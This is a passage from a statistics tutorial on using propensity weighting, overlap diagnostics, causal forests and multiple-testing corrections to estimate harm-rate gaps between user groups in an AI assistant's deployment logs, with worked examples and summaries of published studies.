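The auditor can also adjust for a risk score, which predicts how likely a prompt is to receive a harmful answer. The score can come from a model trained for the purpose or from a language model's guess. *Using LLMs to Directly Guess Conditional Expectations Can Improve Efficiency* (2025) added a language model's guesses about both the treatment and the outcome to the usual embeddings. In data on online jewellery auctions, this gave more precise estimates than embeddings alone. For a harm audit, the score must use only the prompt and not the answer, because the answer comes after the treatment. Even then, the score can hide a gap between groups. If the assistant misreads a dialect, a good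 score will rate prompts in that dialect as risky, so holding the score fixed is much like holding the dialect fixed.

The choice of model also affects the estimate. Ahrens and colleagues studied 258,352 jobs on Amazon's MTurk platform to estimate how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job, using embeddings of the job descriptions as controls. They tried 12 machine-learning models and got estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. The three most accurate models explained about 85% of the variation in filling times in held-out data, and their estimates were all between −0.04 and −0.06. The neural networks explained less than 4%, and their estimates included both −3.9 and 2.1. An auditor should therefore try several models, compare their accuracy on the held-out folds, and distrust a harm gap that appears only with a model that predicts poorly.

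### Why richer text leaves less overlap

Every method so far needs overlap, meaning that both groups occur in every context being compared, or 0 < e(x) < 1. If only group 1 asks a certain kind of question, the log has no group 0 answers to compare with. Scores close to 0 or 1 are also a problem because they can produce very large weights. Analysts therefore usually assume strict overlap, meaning that every score lies between η and 1 − η for some η > 0.

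Adding variables makes unconfoundedness more plausible but overlap less plausible. A prompt may contain dialect, place names and details of the user's life, and a model given the whole prompt may be able to predict the user's group even if no single detail reveals it. Suppose the groups are the same size and each of many independent features occurs in 55% of group 1's prompts and 45% of group 0's. One feature is enough to identify the group correctly 55% of the time, 100 features about 84% of the time, and 400 about 98%.

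D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, proved that under strict overlap no classifier can identify the group with accuracy above 1 − η. If the auditor drops every conversation with a score outside the range from η to 1 − η, the share left is at most

(1 − accuracy) / η.

With 98% accuracy and η = 0.1, at most 20% of the log would remain. Before looking at any harm scores, an auditor can check for this problem by training a classifier to guess the group from the proposed covariates and measuring its accuracy on new conversations.

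Lechner and Mareckova (2025), in *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning*, note that AIPW remains sensitive to extreme propensity scores. In their simulations, double machine learning estimated overall averages well when the groups were not too different, but a modified causal forest was more robust when they differed strongly.

A better remedy is to discard the parts of the text that identify the group but have no bearing on harm. If members of group 1 often mention a particular football club, the auditor doesn't need to match on those mentions. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, developed a method for the extreme case where the treatment is a property of the text, such as politeness, so the full text reveals it perfectly. They train a language model to predict the outcome with and without the treatment, keep only those two predictions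 as a summary of the text, and estimate the propensity score from them. In the benefits and recipes example, the summary would be (20%, 12%) for every benefits question and (4%, 4%) for every recipe question, whatever else the prompt contained.

Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Their method was less biased than the outcome model alone in seven of eight settings. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, though the outcome model's intervals almost never did. In real complaints to a US consumer finance agency, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a reply within 15 days before adjustment, but 20 points more likely after it.

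For a harm audit, the method still needs the groups to overlap in whatever predicts harm. If only group 1 asks about a risky subject, the model has to extrapolate group 0's harm rate from other subjects, and this can be hard to see in the two-number summary. The low coverage is another reason to distrust narrow intervals from text models.

### Trimming and overlap weights

When overlap is poor, the auditor can narrow the comparison. Suppose the log in the example also contains 1,000 questions about asylum, 990 from group 1 and 10 from group 0. These questions have a propensity score of 0.99, so under IPW each of group 0's ten counts as 100 conversations. One more harmful answer to those ten questions would raise group 0's overall rate by about half a point.

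Trimming drops conversations with extreme scores. If the auditor keeps only scores between 0.1 and 0.9, trimming removes the asylum questions, and the gap in the remaining conversations is 4.0 points. But if the true gap in asylum advice is 20 points, the gap over all 21,000 conversations is 4.8 points. The trimmed figure is correct for benefits and recipes, but it leaves out asylum advice, where group 1 fares worst.

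The cutoff can also change the estimate a great deal. Li and colleagues compared the medical spending of white and Hispanic Americans with similar health and demographic characteristics. The estimated gap was $699 with everyone included, $611 after they dropped people with propensity scores outside 0.01 to 0.99, and $1,326 after they dropped those with scores outside 0.05 to 0.95.

"Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting" proposes overlap weights instead, which set h(x) = e(x)(1 − e(x)). Each group 1 conversation gets the weight 1 − e(x) and each group 0 conversation gets e(x), so no weight can exceed 1 and there is no cutoff to choose. In the paper's comparison of white and Asian Americans, IPW gave one Asian woman with an unusually high body mass index almost a third of the total weight for the 1,446 Asian respondents. The largest share under overlap weights was 0.09%. The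 estimated spending gap was $2,253 with IPW and $1,274 with overlap weights, and the standard error with overlap weights was less than a third of the standard error with IPW.

Overlap weights also change the population, but more gradually than trimming, by giving the most weight to conversations that could easily have come from either group. In the example, asylum questions make up 4.8% of the log but would get about 0.2% of the overlap weight, so the gap would again be about 4.0 points. An auditor who uses trimming or overlap weights should say which contexts have little or no weight in the result, particularly if one group depends on the system for them.

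### Checking balance

After matching or weighting, the auditor should check that the groups are alike on each measured characteristic. In the example, the share of benefits questions is 70% in one group and 30% in the other before adjustment, and 50% in both afterwards. Li and colleagues measure the remaining difference by dividing the difference between the weighted means by the standard error of the unweighted difference. In their comparison of white and Asian Americans, IPW left the groups less alike than they were without weighting, with a difference in body mass index of more than 74 standard errors.

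If the propensity model is a logistic regression, overlap weights make the mean of every variable in the model exactly equal across the groups, but combinations of variables can still differ. For example, both groups might have 50% benefits questions and 10% Welsh conversations, while group 1's Welsh conversations are mostly about benefits and group 0's are mostly about recipes. The auditor would have to add that combination to the model to balance it. Li and colleagues also suggest matching first and then applying overlap weights to the matched sample. In a simulation based on hospital patients, this reduced bias by about 40% compared with matching alone.

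All these methods balance only the variables the auditor measured. In the earlier case of disputed disability claims, weighting by question type would leave hard cases at 30% of group 1's weighted conversations and 10% of group 0's, even though the balance check on benefits and recipes would show no difference. If the log recorded difficulty, the auditor could use propensity scores of 0.875 for hard benefits questions and about 0.54 for simple ones, and the 4.0-point gap would disappear.

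## How a causal forest estimates a gap for each context

The propensity methods give one average gap for a whole log. A causal forest estimates the gap in one context by also using conversations from similar contexts, and it learns from the data which similarities matter.

*Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) described the version of the causal forest that most researchers now use. Rehill (2024) reviewed 133 applied papers in *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* and found that 69 named grf, the software package for this version, and only seven named other software instead.

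### Taking out what the context predicts

The algorithm begins with two prediction models. One predicts the harm rate from the context without using the group, m(x) = E[Y | X = x]. The other is the propensity score, e(x). The grf package fits a random forest for each and predicts each conversation using only trees that did not learn from it, which does the same job as cross-fitting. Subtracting the predictions leaves two residuals:

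Ỹ = Y − m(X) and W̃ = W − e(X).

In the example, group 1 asked 70% of the benefits questions and 17.6% of all benefits answers were harmful, so e = 0.7 and m = 0.176. W̃ is then 0.3 for a benefits question from group 1 and −0.7 for one from group 0. Ỹ is 0.824 for a harmful answer and −0.176 for a harmless one.

The gap in a context is the slope of a regression of one residual on the other:

τ(x) = Cov(W̃, Ỹ | X = x) / Var(W̃ | X = x).

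For benefits questions, Ỹ averages 0.20 − 0.176 = 0.024 in group 1 and 0.12 − 0.176 = −0.056 in group 0. This gives

- covariance: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.024 + 0.3 × (−0.7) × (−0.056) = 0.0168,
- variance: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,
- gap: 0.0168 / 0.21 = 0.08.

Subtracting 12% from 20% would have been quicker, but residuals are useful when a set of conversations mixes several contexts, as the starting set in every tree does. Across all 20,000 conversations, dividing the covariance of 0.0084 by the variance of 0.21 gives a slope of 0.04, which is an adjusted gap of 4 points. Without residuals, the algorithm would start from the raw gap of 8.8 points and would have to use splits to remove the confounding.

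Athey and colleagues tested the use of residuals in simulations with 800 observations and 10 variables. When there was confounding but no treatment effect, using residuals cut the mean squared error from 0.112 to 0.027. When there was confounding and the treatment effect varied, it cut the error from 0.192 to 0.091. Without confounding, it made almost no difference.

### Choosing the splits

A decision tree divides data step by step, using one variable at a time, into small sets called leaves. For each tree in a causal forest, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the log and divides it at random into two halves. It uses one half to choose the splits. At each step it considers a random selection of the context variables and looks for the split with the highest score:

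(n_left × n_right / n²) × (τ̂_left − τ̂_right)².

Here n_left and n_right are the numbers of conversations on the two sides, n is their total, and τ̂_left and τ̂_right are the estimated gaps. The score is high when the gaps differ a lot. The fraction in front is largest for an even split, so a split that cuts off only a few conversations needs a bigger difference between the gaps to be chosen.

An ordinary random forest that predicts harm uses the same formula with harm rates in place of gaps, so the two kinds of forest can split the data quite differently. The table compares four ways of dividing the 20,000 conversations in half. The figures for model version and language are additional assumptions.

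| Split | Harm rates on the two sides | Gaps on the two sides | Ordinary forest's score | Causal forest's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits or recipes | 17.6%, 4% | 8, 0 points | 0.0046 | 0.25 × 0.08² = 0.0016 |
| Odd or even minute | 10.8%, 10.8% | 4, 4 points | 0 | 0 |
| Old or new model version | 13.8%, 7.8% | 4, 4 points | 0.0009 | 0 |
| English or Spanish | 10.8%, 10.8% | 12, −4 points | 0 | 0.0064 |

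The old model version is worse for everyone, so an ordinary forest would split on model version but a causal forest would not. Language does not change the overall harm rate, so an ordinary forest would not split on it. A causal forest would, because group 1 does much worse than group 0 in English and somewhat better in Spanish. In real data, noise would raise the score for an irrelevant variable, such as the minute, slightly above zero, to about 0.00002 with all 20,000 conversations.

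Estimating two new gaps for every possible split would be slow, so Athey and colleagues use a shortcut. They give each conversation a number that measures how far it pulls the current gap up or down. When the residuals average zero, that number is

ρ = W̃ × (Ỹ − W̃ × τ̂) / Var(W̃),

where τ̂ is the gap before the split. The algorithm then looks for the split that best separates high values of ρ from low ones, just as an ordinary regression tree would. In the example, ρ averages 0.04 for benefits questions and −0.04 for recipes, and the score is again 0.0016. After each split, the algorithm recalculates ρ on both sides and searches again, until the leaves are small.

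Honest estimation uses one half of the subsample to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the gap in each leaf. If the same half did both, the estimates would exaggerate the differences between leaves. Suppose the true gap is 4 points everywhere and the algorithm tries hundreds of splits. It will choose one where the gaps differ by chance, and estimates from the same conversations would show the same false difference. Because the algorithm draws and divides a new subsample for each tree, every conversation helps to choose splits in some trees and to estimate gaps in others.

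### From trees to an estimate

To estimate the gap in a context x, the algorithm finds the leaf that x falls into in each tree and counts how often each conversation shares that leaf. With B trees, conversation i gets the weight

αᵢ(x) = (1/B) Σ_b 1{i is in the same leaf as x in tree b} / (number of conversations in that leaf).

Each tree gives weight only to conversations from the estimation half of its subsample. A conversation that shares a leaf of 50 conversations with x in half of the trees gets a weight of 0.5 / 50 = 0.01. The weights add up to 1. If x is a benefits question in English, most of the weight goes to other English benefits questions, while conversations from odd and even minutes count equally.

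The estimate is the residual regression again, now with these weights:

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) (W̃ᵢ − W̄)(Ỹᵢ − Ȳ) / Σ αᵢ(x) (W̃ᵢ − W̄)²,

where W̄ and Ȳ are the weighted averages of the residuals. An earlier version by Wager and Athey estimated a gap in every leaf and averaged the results. Athey and colleagues prefer a single weighted regression because estimates from tiny samples can be biased for many of the quantities their method covers, and averaging does not remove bias.

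The method needs overlap because the denominator shrinks when nearly all the questions in a context come from one group. In the earlier example, 99% of asylum questions came from group 1, so their residual variance was 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, compared with 0.21 for benefits questions. At the same noise level, an auditor would need about 21 times as many asylum questions as benefits questions for equal precision. Rehill found that 72 of the 133 applied papers relied on adjusting for measured variables, but only 23 papers reported a check of overlap.

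### Confidence intervals

The grf package estimates the variance by growing the trees in small groups, which statisticians call little bags. Each group uses a different random half of the log. If the log contained enough data to settle the gap in a context, groups that saw different halves would give similar answers. With ℓ trees in each group, the variance estimate is

(variance of the group averages) − (average variance within groups) / (ℓ − 1).

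The subtraction removes the disagreement that comes from growing only a few trees per group. The package applies this formula to each tree's contribution to the regression equation, then divides by the square of the residual variance to put the result on the scale of the gap. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The formula can give a negative variance when there are too few trees, so an auditor who wants intervals should grow thousands of trees.

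Estimating the gap precisely in any one context takes a lot of data. With the harm rates in the example, it takes about 1,450 benefits questions to get the standard error of the benefits gap down to 2 points, and the interval would still run from about 4 to 12 points.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wager and Athey proved that, as the data grow, the forest's estimate for a context chosen in advance converges on the true effect. They also proved that its errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that their variance can be estimated from the forest itself. To their knowledge, no one had proved this much for any type of random forest before.

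Some of the conditions concern the data. The observations must be independent, unconfoundedness and strict overlap must hold, the context variables must be continuous, and both groups' harm rates must change gradually with the context. A deployment log does not meet all these conditions. Tasks and languages are categories. One user may also have many conversations, so the auditor should draw the subsamples by user, as with the folds in cross-fitting.

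The forest must also meet certain conditions. Its trees must be honest, every variable must have some minimum chance of being used at each split, and each split must put at least a fixed share, α, of the conversations it divides on each side. The size of the subsamples must grow in proportion to n^β, with β below 1 but above a certain minimum. With five variables and α = 0.2, that minimum is about 0.97 even if every variable is equally likely to be used, so the subsamples must grow almost as fast as the number of logged conversations.

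Athey and colleagues extended the result to forests that use weighted regressions and proved that intervals based on little bags are valid in large samples. Their theory covers residuals from models trained on separate data. For the theorems to apply exactly, they recommend computing the residuals with cross-fitting, though grf's default is faster.

These guarantees hold for one context at a time. If an auditor picks the context with the largest estimate out of hundreds, that context's 95% interval will miss the true gap more than 5% of the time, so the search for the worst contexts needs separate tests.

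The guarantees can also fail in samples of realistic size. Wager and Athey simulated 10,000 observations with an effect that rose to a sharp peak in one corner. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time with two variables, but only 73% of the time with eight, six of them irrelevant. The intervals missed mainly because the forest averaged the peak with its lower surroundings, which biased the estimates. This is a particular problem for a harm audit because the auditor is looking for such peaks. If group 1's harm gap is large only for a narrow kind of benefits question, the forest will probably find the right area but understate the gap.

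### Where single trees go wrong

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, proved that individual causal trees can be very inaccurate in some places even when the treatment is randomised and has the same effect on everyone, so that there is no confounding and no variation in the effect to find. Their trees had no minimum leaf size beyond what the calculation required, and no rule against lopsided splits.

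When the effect is constant, splits differ only because of noise. Averages over fewer observations are noisier, so the largest apparent difference often comes from cutting off a few observations at the edge of a variable's range. According to their results, in large samples the first split has at least an 18% chance of leaving at most √n observations on one side. With 20,000 conversations, √n is about 141. If those 141 conversations were divided evenly between the groups and had a harm rate of 10%, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 percentage points.

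Cattaneo and colleagues proved that the largest error anywhere in the tree can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size n. Quadrupling the data halves the typical error of an ordinary average. Halving an error that shrinks like n^(−0.05) takes about a million times as much data, and the theorem rules out even that rate as a general guarantee. Honest estimation barely improves the result, because it stops noise from exaggerating the estimate in a tiny leaf but doesn't make the leaf larger.

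Because few observations fall in the bad leaves, a tree's error averaged over all observations can be small even if the tree shows a false hot spot among, say, the longest prompts or the most recent dates.

Cattaneo and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations with 1,000 observations and two variables. The errors were larger near the edges of the variables' range than in the middle, and larger in deeper trees. They found a similar pattern in data from a US job training experiment after shuffling participants' characteristics within the treatment and control groups, which removed any real relationship between those characteristics and the effect. Errors were largest where there were few participants.

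This is consistent with Wager and Athey's theorem, which requires every split to leave at least a fixed share of the data on each side, ruling out the tiny leaves. Cattaneo and colleagues argue that the theorem therefore covers a more restricted algorithm than the one many people use. Their own theorems cover only single trees. A forest averages over many trees, so one bad leaf has little influence, but averaging helps less if many trees split around the same unlucky conversations. It is still an open question how accurate forests are without the balance rule.

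An auditor can enforce a balance rule, but it makes small groups of conversations harder to isolate. Asylum questions made up 4.8% of the log in the earlier example. If each split had to leave at least 20% of the conversations on each side, a tree could not separate asylum questions until splits on other variables had raised their share to at least 20% of the remaining conversations. A smaller minimum, such as 5%, would be a reasonable compromise, provided the auditor also reports how many conversations from each group each estimate uses.

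### When honest estimation costs accuracy

Honest estimation also has a drawback, because each tree has only half as much data for choosing its splits. In *Honesty in Causal Forests*, Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) compared honest forests with adaptive ones, which use the same data for splits and estimates, on 7,500 benchmark datasets. Each dataset had 4,802 observations and 58 variables from a real infant health programme, with simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. In 496 datasets neither forest could detect any variation in the effect, which left 7,004 to compare.

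The adaptive forest was more accurate in about 75% of the datasets. Where the effect varied most relative to the noise, the honest forest needed up to 27% more data to match it. In the 10% of datasets with the weakest signal, the honest forest needed about 7% less data to match the adaptive forest. The adaptive forest's estimates varied more from sample to sample, but it found the important variables more often, and its errors from missing them were smaller.

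The signal in harm audits may often be closer to the weak end. Hou and Fernández-Loría measure the signal by dividing the variance of the true effects by the variance of the noise. In the benefits and recipes example, the gap varies from 0 to 8 points, but the ratio is only 0.0016 / 0.091, or about 0.02, because a yes-or-no outcome is very noisy. A large log can make up for a weak signal, so the best choice for an audit depends on the size of its log.

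The study also assigned treatment at random, so it does not show which forest handles confounding better. It compared the forests on the accuracy of their estimates, and Hou and Fernández-Loría still recommend honest forests for confidence intervals and tests. They suggest that analysts who also want the most accurate individual estimates could fit a separate adaptive forest. An auditor who intends to accuse a system of treating a group worse needs confidence intervals, so honest estimation is the better default.

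### Meta-learners and Bayesian forests

A causal forest is one of several ways to estimate τ(x). Others include meta-learners, which turn any prediction method into an estimator of effects. The simplest, the T-learner, fits a separate model of harm for each group and subtracts the predictions. Both models may predict harm well and still together give a poor estimate of the gap. For instance, if group 0 has much less data, its model may be smoother than group 1's, and the difference between their predictions will vary even where the true gap is constant.

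The R-learner avoids this by using the same residuals as a causal forest. It chooses the function τ that minimises

(1/n) Σ [ Ỹᵢ − W̃ᵢ × τ(Xᵢ) ]² + a penalty for complexity.

For benefits questions alone, and without the penalty, the answer is again 0.0168 / 0.21 = 0.08. Rehill describes the causal forest as a kind of R-learner. An auditor could minimise the same expression with a neural network that reads the prompts directly, whereas a forest requires someone to turn the prompts into variables first. Rehill suggests that companies with a lot of data and machine-learning staff are more likely to want a meta-learner, while researchers who have less data and need good standard errors are more likely to benefit from a causal forest. Most outside auditors, like these researchers, have less data and need good standard errors.

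Bayesian methods add up many small trees and report a range of plausible effects given the data and some prior assumptions. The best known is Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). A later variant, the Bayesian causal forest, uses separate sets of trees for the baseline outcome and the effect, so an analyst can build in the assumption that the effect varies less than the outcome, which seems sensible for harm gaps. These methods can be very accurate, and Wager and Athey note that a BART method won a 2016 competition for estimating causal effects. However, Cattaneo and colleagues cite a proof that BART's fitting algorithm can take more steps to converge as the dataset grows, which could be a problem for a log with millions of conversations.

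### Which variables matter

A forest of 2,000 trees gives an estimate for every context but no simple account of what drives the differences. Counting how often the trees split on each variable gives a rough idea. Bénard and Josse (2025), in *Variable importance for causal forests*, use a measure with a clearer meaning, which is the share of the variation in the effect that is lost without a given variable:

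I(j) = ( Var[τ(X)] − Var[E(τ(X) | all variables except j)] ) / Var[τ(X)].

In the example, the gap depends only on question type. If that variable is removed and can't be inferred from the rest of the log, the best estimate is 4 points for every conversation. All the variation is lost, so the importance of question type is 1. The importance of the minute is 0.

To estimate I(j), Bénard and Josse drop the variable, grow the forest again and compare the two sets of estimates. The dropped variable may be a confounder, so they calculate the residuals with all the variables and drop it only afterwards. That is enough if the confounder does not influence the size of the effect, but otherwise the new forest can be biased.

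Suppose group 1 asked 90% of the benefits questions and half of the recipe questions. The two kinds are still equally common, and the gaps are still 8 points for benefits and 0 for recipes. The residual variance, e(x)(1 − e(x)), would be 0.09 for benefits and 0.25 for recipes. A regression that does not separate the two kinds gives more weight to recipes and returns a gap of 2.1 points, although the average is 4. Bénard and Josse correct for this with an extra term based on the covariance between the effect and e(x)(1 − e(x)), which restores the estimate to 4. In the original example, e(x)(1 − e(x)) is 0.21 for both kinds of question, so no correction is needed.

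A relevant variable can score low if another variable carries the same information. If the log also recorded which web page the user came from, and that page revealed whether the question was about benefits, the forest could lose either variable without losing any information, so both would have an importance of 0. Bénard and Josse recommend dropping such variables together. For a deployment log, an auditor might group everything that describes the request, such as topic, prompt length and embedding, and compare it with everything that describes the product, such as the model version and the developer's instructions.

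## Testing whether gaps differ and ranking the contexts

A causal forest estimates a gap for every context, but an auditor who sorts the contexts and reports the largest estimate will usually overstate that gap. Suppose the auditor compares 200 separate contexts, the true gap is zero in all of them, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The largest estimate will be about 5.5 points on average. Its ordinary 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 9.4 points, which looks like clear evidence of a gap.

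Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A context ranks first partly because chance made its estimate too high, and small contexts have the largest errors. Honest estimation does not prevent this, because the auditor still picks the largest of many noisy estimates. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, simulated cancer trials in which the treatment helped most patients and had no effect on the rest. A causal forest search still reported a harmful subgroup in 98% of the trials. Its thresholds were deliberately permissive, but the reported hazard ratio (the risk with treatment relative to the risk without it) was also 57% too high on average.

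Ordinary confidence intervals fail for the same reason. According to *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026), if m subgroups tie for the largest true effect, an ordinary 95% lower bound for the subgroup with the largest estimated effect holds with probability 0.95^m, which is 60% for ten tied subgroups. More data may not help. Imai (2026), in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, reported simulations in which a causal forest ranked people and the analyst then chose the top fraction with the largest estimated effect. Ordinary bounds held 84% of the time with 100 observations and 72% with 2,500. Uniform bounds, which are wide enough to hold for every fraction at once, held about 95% of the time at every sample size.

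### Testing whether the gaps vary

Before looking for the largest gap, the auditor should test whether the forest has found any real variation. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, treat a model's predictions as a rough guide that may be wrong, and check them on data that did not produce them. An auditor would divide the users at random into two halves, grow the forest on one half, and use it to predict the gap τ̂(X) for each conversation in the other. A regression on that second half then gives the best linear predictor of the true gaps. Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, use a simple form of it:

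Ỹ = β₁ × W̃ + β₂ × W̃ × (τ̂(X) − average τ̂) + error,

where Ỹ and W̃ are the same residuals the forest uses. The coefficient β₁ captures the average gap, and β₂ is the amount by which the true gap rises, on average, when the predicted gap rises by one point. If the predictions are pure noise, or the gap is the same everywhere, β₂ is 0. If they have the right spread, it is 1.

Suppose the forest predicts a gap of 10 points for benefits questions and −2 for recipes, when the true gaps are 8 and 0. The predictions differ by 12 points and the true gaps by 8, so β₂ is 8/12, or about 0.67. Multiplying each prediction's distance from the average of 4 by β₂ gives the true gaps of 8 and 0.

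Chernozhukov and colleagues also simulated a treatment with no effect. A random forest trained on half of 1,000 observations still predicted effects that varied from person to person. Replacing the forest's predictions with the best linear predictor cut the typical error by an average of 65% over 1,000 repetitions.

A significant β₂ is evidence that the measured gaps vary, but not that the system causes the variation. Chernozhukov and colleagues developed the test for randomised experiments. In the earlier example of disputed disability claims, β₂ would be positive because the unrecorded difficulty creates an 8-point gap in benefits advice and none in recipes.

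The gaps may also differ when β₂ is insignificant. Athey and Wager analysed data simulated from a US school experiment with 10,391 pupils. Their estimate of β₂ was 0.32 with a standard error of 0.31, so the general test was not significant. But the organisers had named two variables of interest in advance, and a separate test of one of them, pupils' existing beliefs about whether intelligence can change, gave a p-value of 0.003. An auditor who already suspects a context should therefore name it before the analysis and test it directly. Imai adds that naming hypotheses in advance makes the analyst accountable, but the analyst must still correct for testing several of them.

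### Comparing the most and least affected conversations

The auditor can also sort the second half of the log by predicted gap, cut it into fifths, and estimate the average gap in each fifth with AIPW. Chernozhukov and colleagues call these averages sorted group average treatment effects. If the forest were accurate, the top two fifths of the example log would contain only benefits questions and have gaps of 8 points each, the middle fifth would contain a mix of questions and have a gap of 4, and the bottom two would have no gap. Averages over fifths are much easier to estimate than the gap in a single narrow context.

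The auditor compares the average characteristics of the top and bottom fifths to find out what kinds of conversations the top fifth contains. Here, benefits questions would make up all of the top fifth and none of the bottom fifth. The comparison describes the two fifths but doesn't show which characteristics affect the gap. If most benefits questions also arrived in the morning, the top fifth would contain more morning conversations, even though the time of day has no effect on the gap.

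The results can depend on the model and on how the data are divided. Imai tested whether the effects of a job training programme differed across five sorted groups of its 722 participants. With a single division of the data, the causal forest gave a p-value of 0.08. With cross-fitting it gave a p-value below 0.001, while BART, the Bayesian tree method, gave 0.80. An auditor who divided the data only once could unintentionally report a lucky result. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend dividing the data many times and reporting the median estimate, p-value and interval endpoints.

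### Scoring a ranking

Rank-weighted average treatment effects measure how well a ranking puts the largest effects first. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start from a curve:

TOC(u) = average gap in the top fraction u of the ranking − average gap overall.

A useless ranking gives a curve that is zero everywhere. The area under it, called the AUTOC, summarises the curve in one number. The Qini coefficient multiplies the curve by u before taking the area, so the top of the ranking counts for less.

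The choice between the AUTOC and the Qini coefficient matters when the gap is concentrated in a small context. If a ranking puts all the benefits questions first, the AUTOC is 2.8 points and the Qini coefficient is 1.0. In a log where the gap is 40 points in 1% of conversations and zero in the rest, a perfect ranking has an AUTOC of 1.8 but a Qini coefficient of only 0.2. The AUTOC is therefore the better choice for an auditor looking for small contexts with large gaps.

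The score works for any ranking that comes from separate data. An auditor could compare the forest's ranking with a simpler ranking by overall harm rate, which is easier to estimate. The simpler ranking fails when a context is bad for everyone, like the old model version in the earlier table. Yadlowsky and colleagues applied the scores to two large trials of blood pressure treatment and found no significant evidence that the effects varied, but they did find such evidence in a large advertising trial.

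### Estimating the largest gaps without the winner's curse

Held-out confirmation is the simplest remedy. The auditor uses half of the users to choose, say, three contexts, then estimates the gaps in those three from the other half. Because the second half was not used to choose the contexts, its estimates are free of the winner's curse, and the auditor corrects for only three tests instead of 200. But each step uses only half the data.

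León and Anderson instead use all the data and estimate how much the selection inflated the result. They repeatedly reweight the patients at random, which shifts the estimates for all the candidate subgroups together, and pick the winner each time. They take the winners' average upward shift as the inflation and subtract it, with a further small-sample adjustment. In their simulations, the causal forest's estimates were 57% too high before the correction and about 10% too low after it. The correction did not reduce false alarms, because it changes only the size of an effect the search has already reported. Their theory also requires the candidate subgroups to be fixed before the search, but a forest generates its own.

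Shrinkage moves each estimate towards the average, and moves noisy estimates further:

shrunken gap = average gap + V / (V + SE²) × (estimate − average gap),

where V is the variance of the true gaps across contexts and SE is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose the average gap is 4 points and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 4. An estimate of 12 points with a standard error of 4 shrinks to 8, while an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1 shrinks only to 9.6. The second context now ranks first. The formula works well on average, but it will understate the gap in a small context that really is exceptional.

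### When the forest has already shrunk a gap too far

Machine-learning models also shrink effect estimates during training, sometimes too much. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, propose a way to detect and correct this. Their "groups" are categories such as countries, which correspond to contexts here, not the two user groups. For each group, they average the model's predicted effects and subtract the effect measured directly in a randomised experiment. The difference, B, is the group bias, and they test it by dividing it by its standard error.

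Subtracting all of B would add noise in small groups, so they subtract only a share of it. The ideal share is

γ = b² / (b² + σ²),

where b is the true bias and σ is the standard error of B. If a forest predicts an average gap of 6 points in a context where the true gap is 10, the true bias is −4. With a standard error of 2, γ is 0.8, and the correction raises the prediction to 9.2 points on average. With a standard error of 4, γ is 0.5 and the corrected prediction averages 8. In practice b is unknown, so the analyst estimates γ from the data and checks the result on a separate sample.

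Persson and colleagues tried this on an experiment at the travel site Booking.com with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. The existing model predicted much less variation between countries than the experiment showed. Its bias ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations of the measured country effects among the smallest countries, but stayed within ±1 for the five largest. Every version of the correction reduced the most extreme upward error to just over 1 standard deviation. Subtracting the full bias made the most extreme downward error worse by almost one standard deviation, but the partial corrections did not.

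An auditor with only a log has no experiment to check the forest against, but could detect excessive shrinkage by comparing the forest's average prediction in a context with a separate AIPW estimate for that context. This comparison would miss an unmeasured confounder, because both estimates would share the error.

Persson and colleagues also warn against averaging ratios. Group 1's harm rate is 1.67 times group 0's for benefits questions (20% against 12%) and equal to it for recipes (4% each). The plain average of the two ratios is 1.33, but the ratio of the adjusted rates is 12% / 8%, or 1.5. Weighting each ratio by group 0's harm rate gives the right answer, (12 × 1.67 + 4 × 1) / 16 = 1.5. Persson and colleagues state that the plain average is never too low, but in this example it is 1.33 when the correct ratio is 1.5.

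### Correcting for many tests

If all 200 true gaps are zero, about ten contexts will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. With 200 contexts and a standard error of 2 points, an estimate would have to exceed about 7.3 points to be significant, instead of 3.9 without the correction.

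The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged contexts that are false alarms. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × its position / 200, and flags every context up to that point. This suits an internal search, where engineers will investigate each flagged context anyway, but the stricter rule is better for a public accusation about one context.

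*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for reporting an exploratory search. The researchers tested an AI tool that helps people write stories about their own lives under a future policy, in one experiment on science funding (1,007 participants) and another on satellite cybersecurity (894). They compared it with reading an expert's story and with using the tool to write about something unrelated. They then grew causal forests to see whose feeling of closeness to the issue changed most, and summarised each forest with a linear regression that predicted the estimated effects from participants' characteristics. The table lists the characteristics with p-values below 0.05. The q-value is the p-value corrected for the false discovery rate.

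| Experiment | Compared with | Characteristic | Coefficient | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | Familiarity with the issue | −0.36 | < 0.001 | ≤ 0.001 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | Age | −0.21 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | Personal distress | −0.18 | 0.018 | 0.099 |
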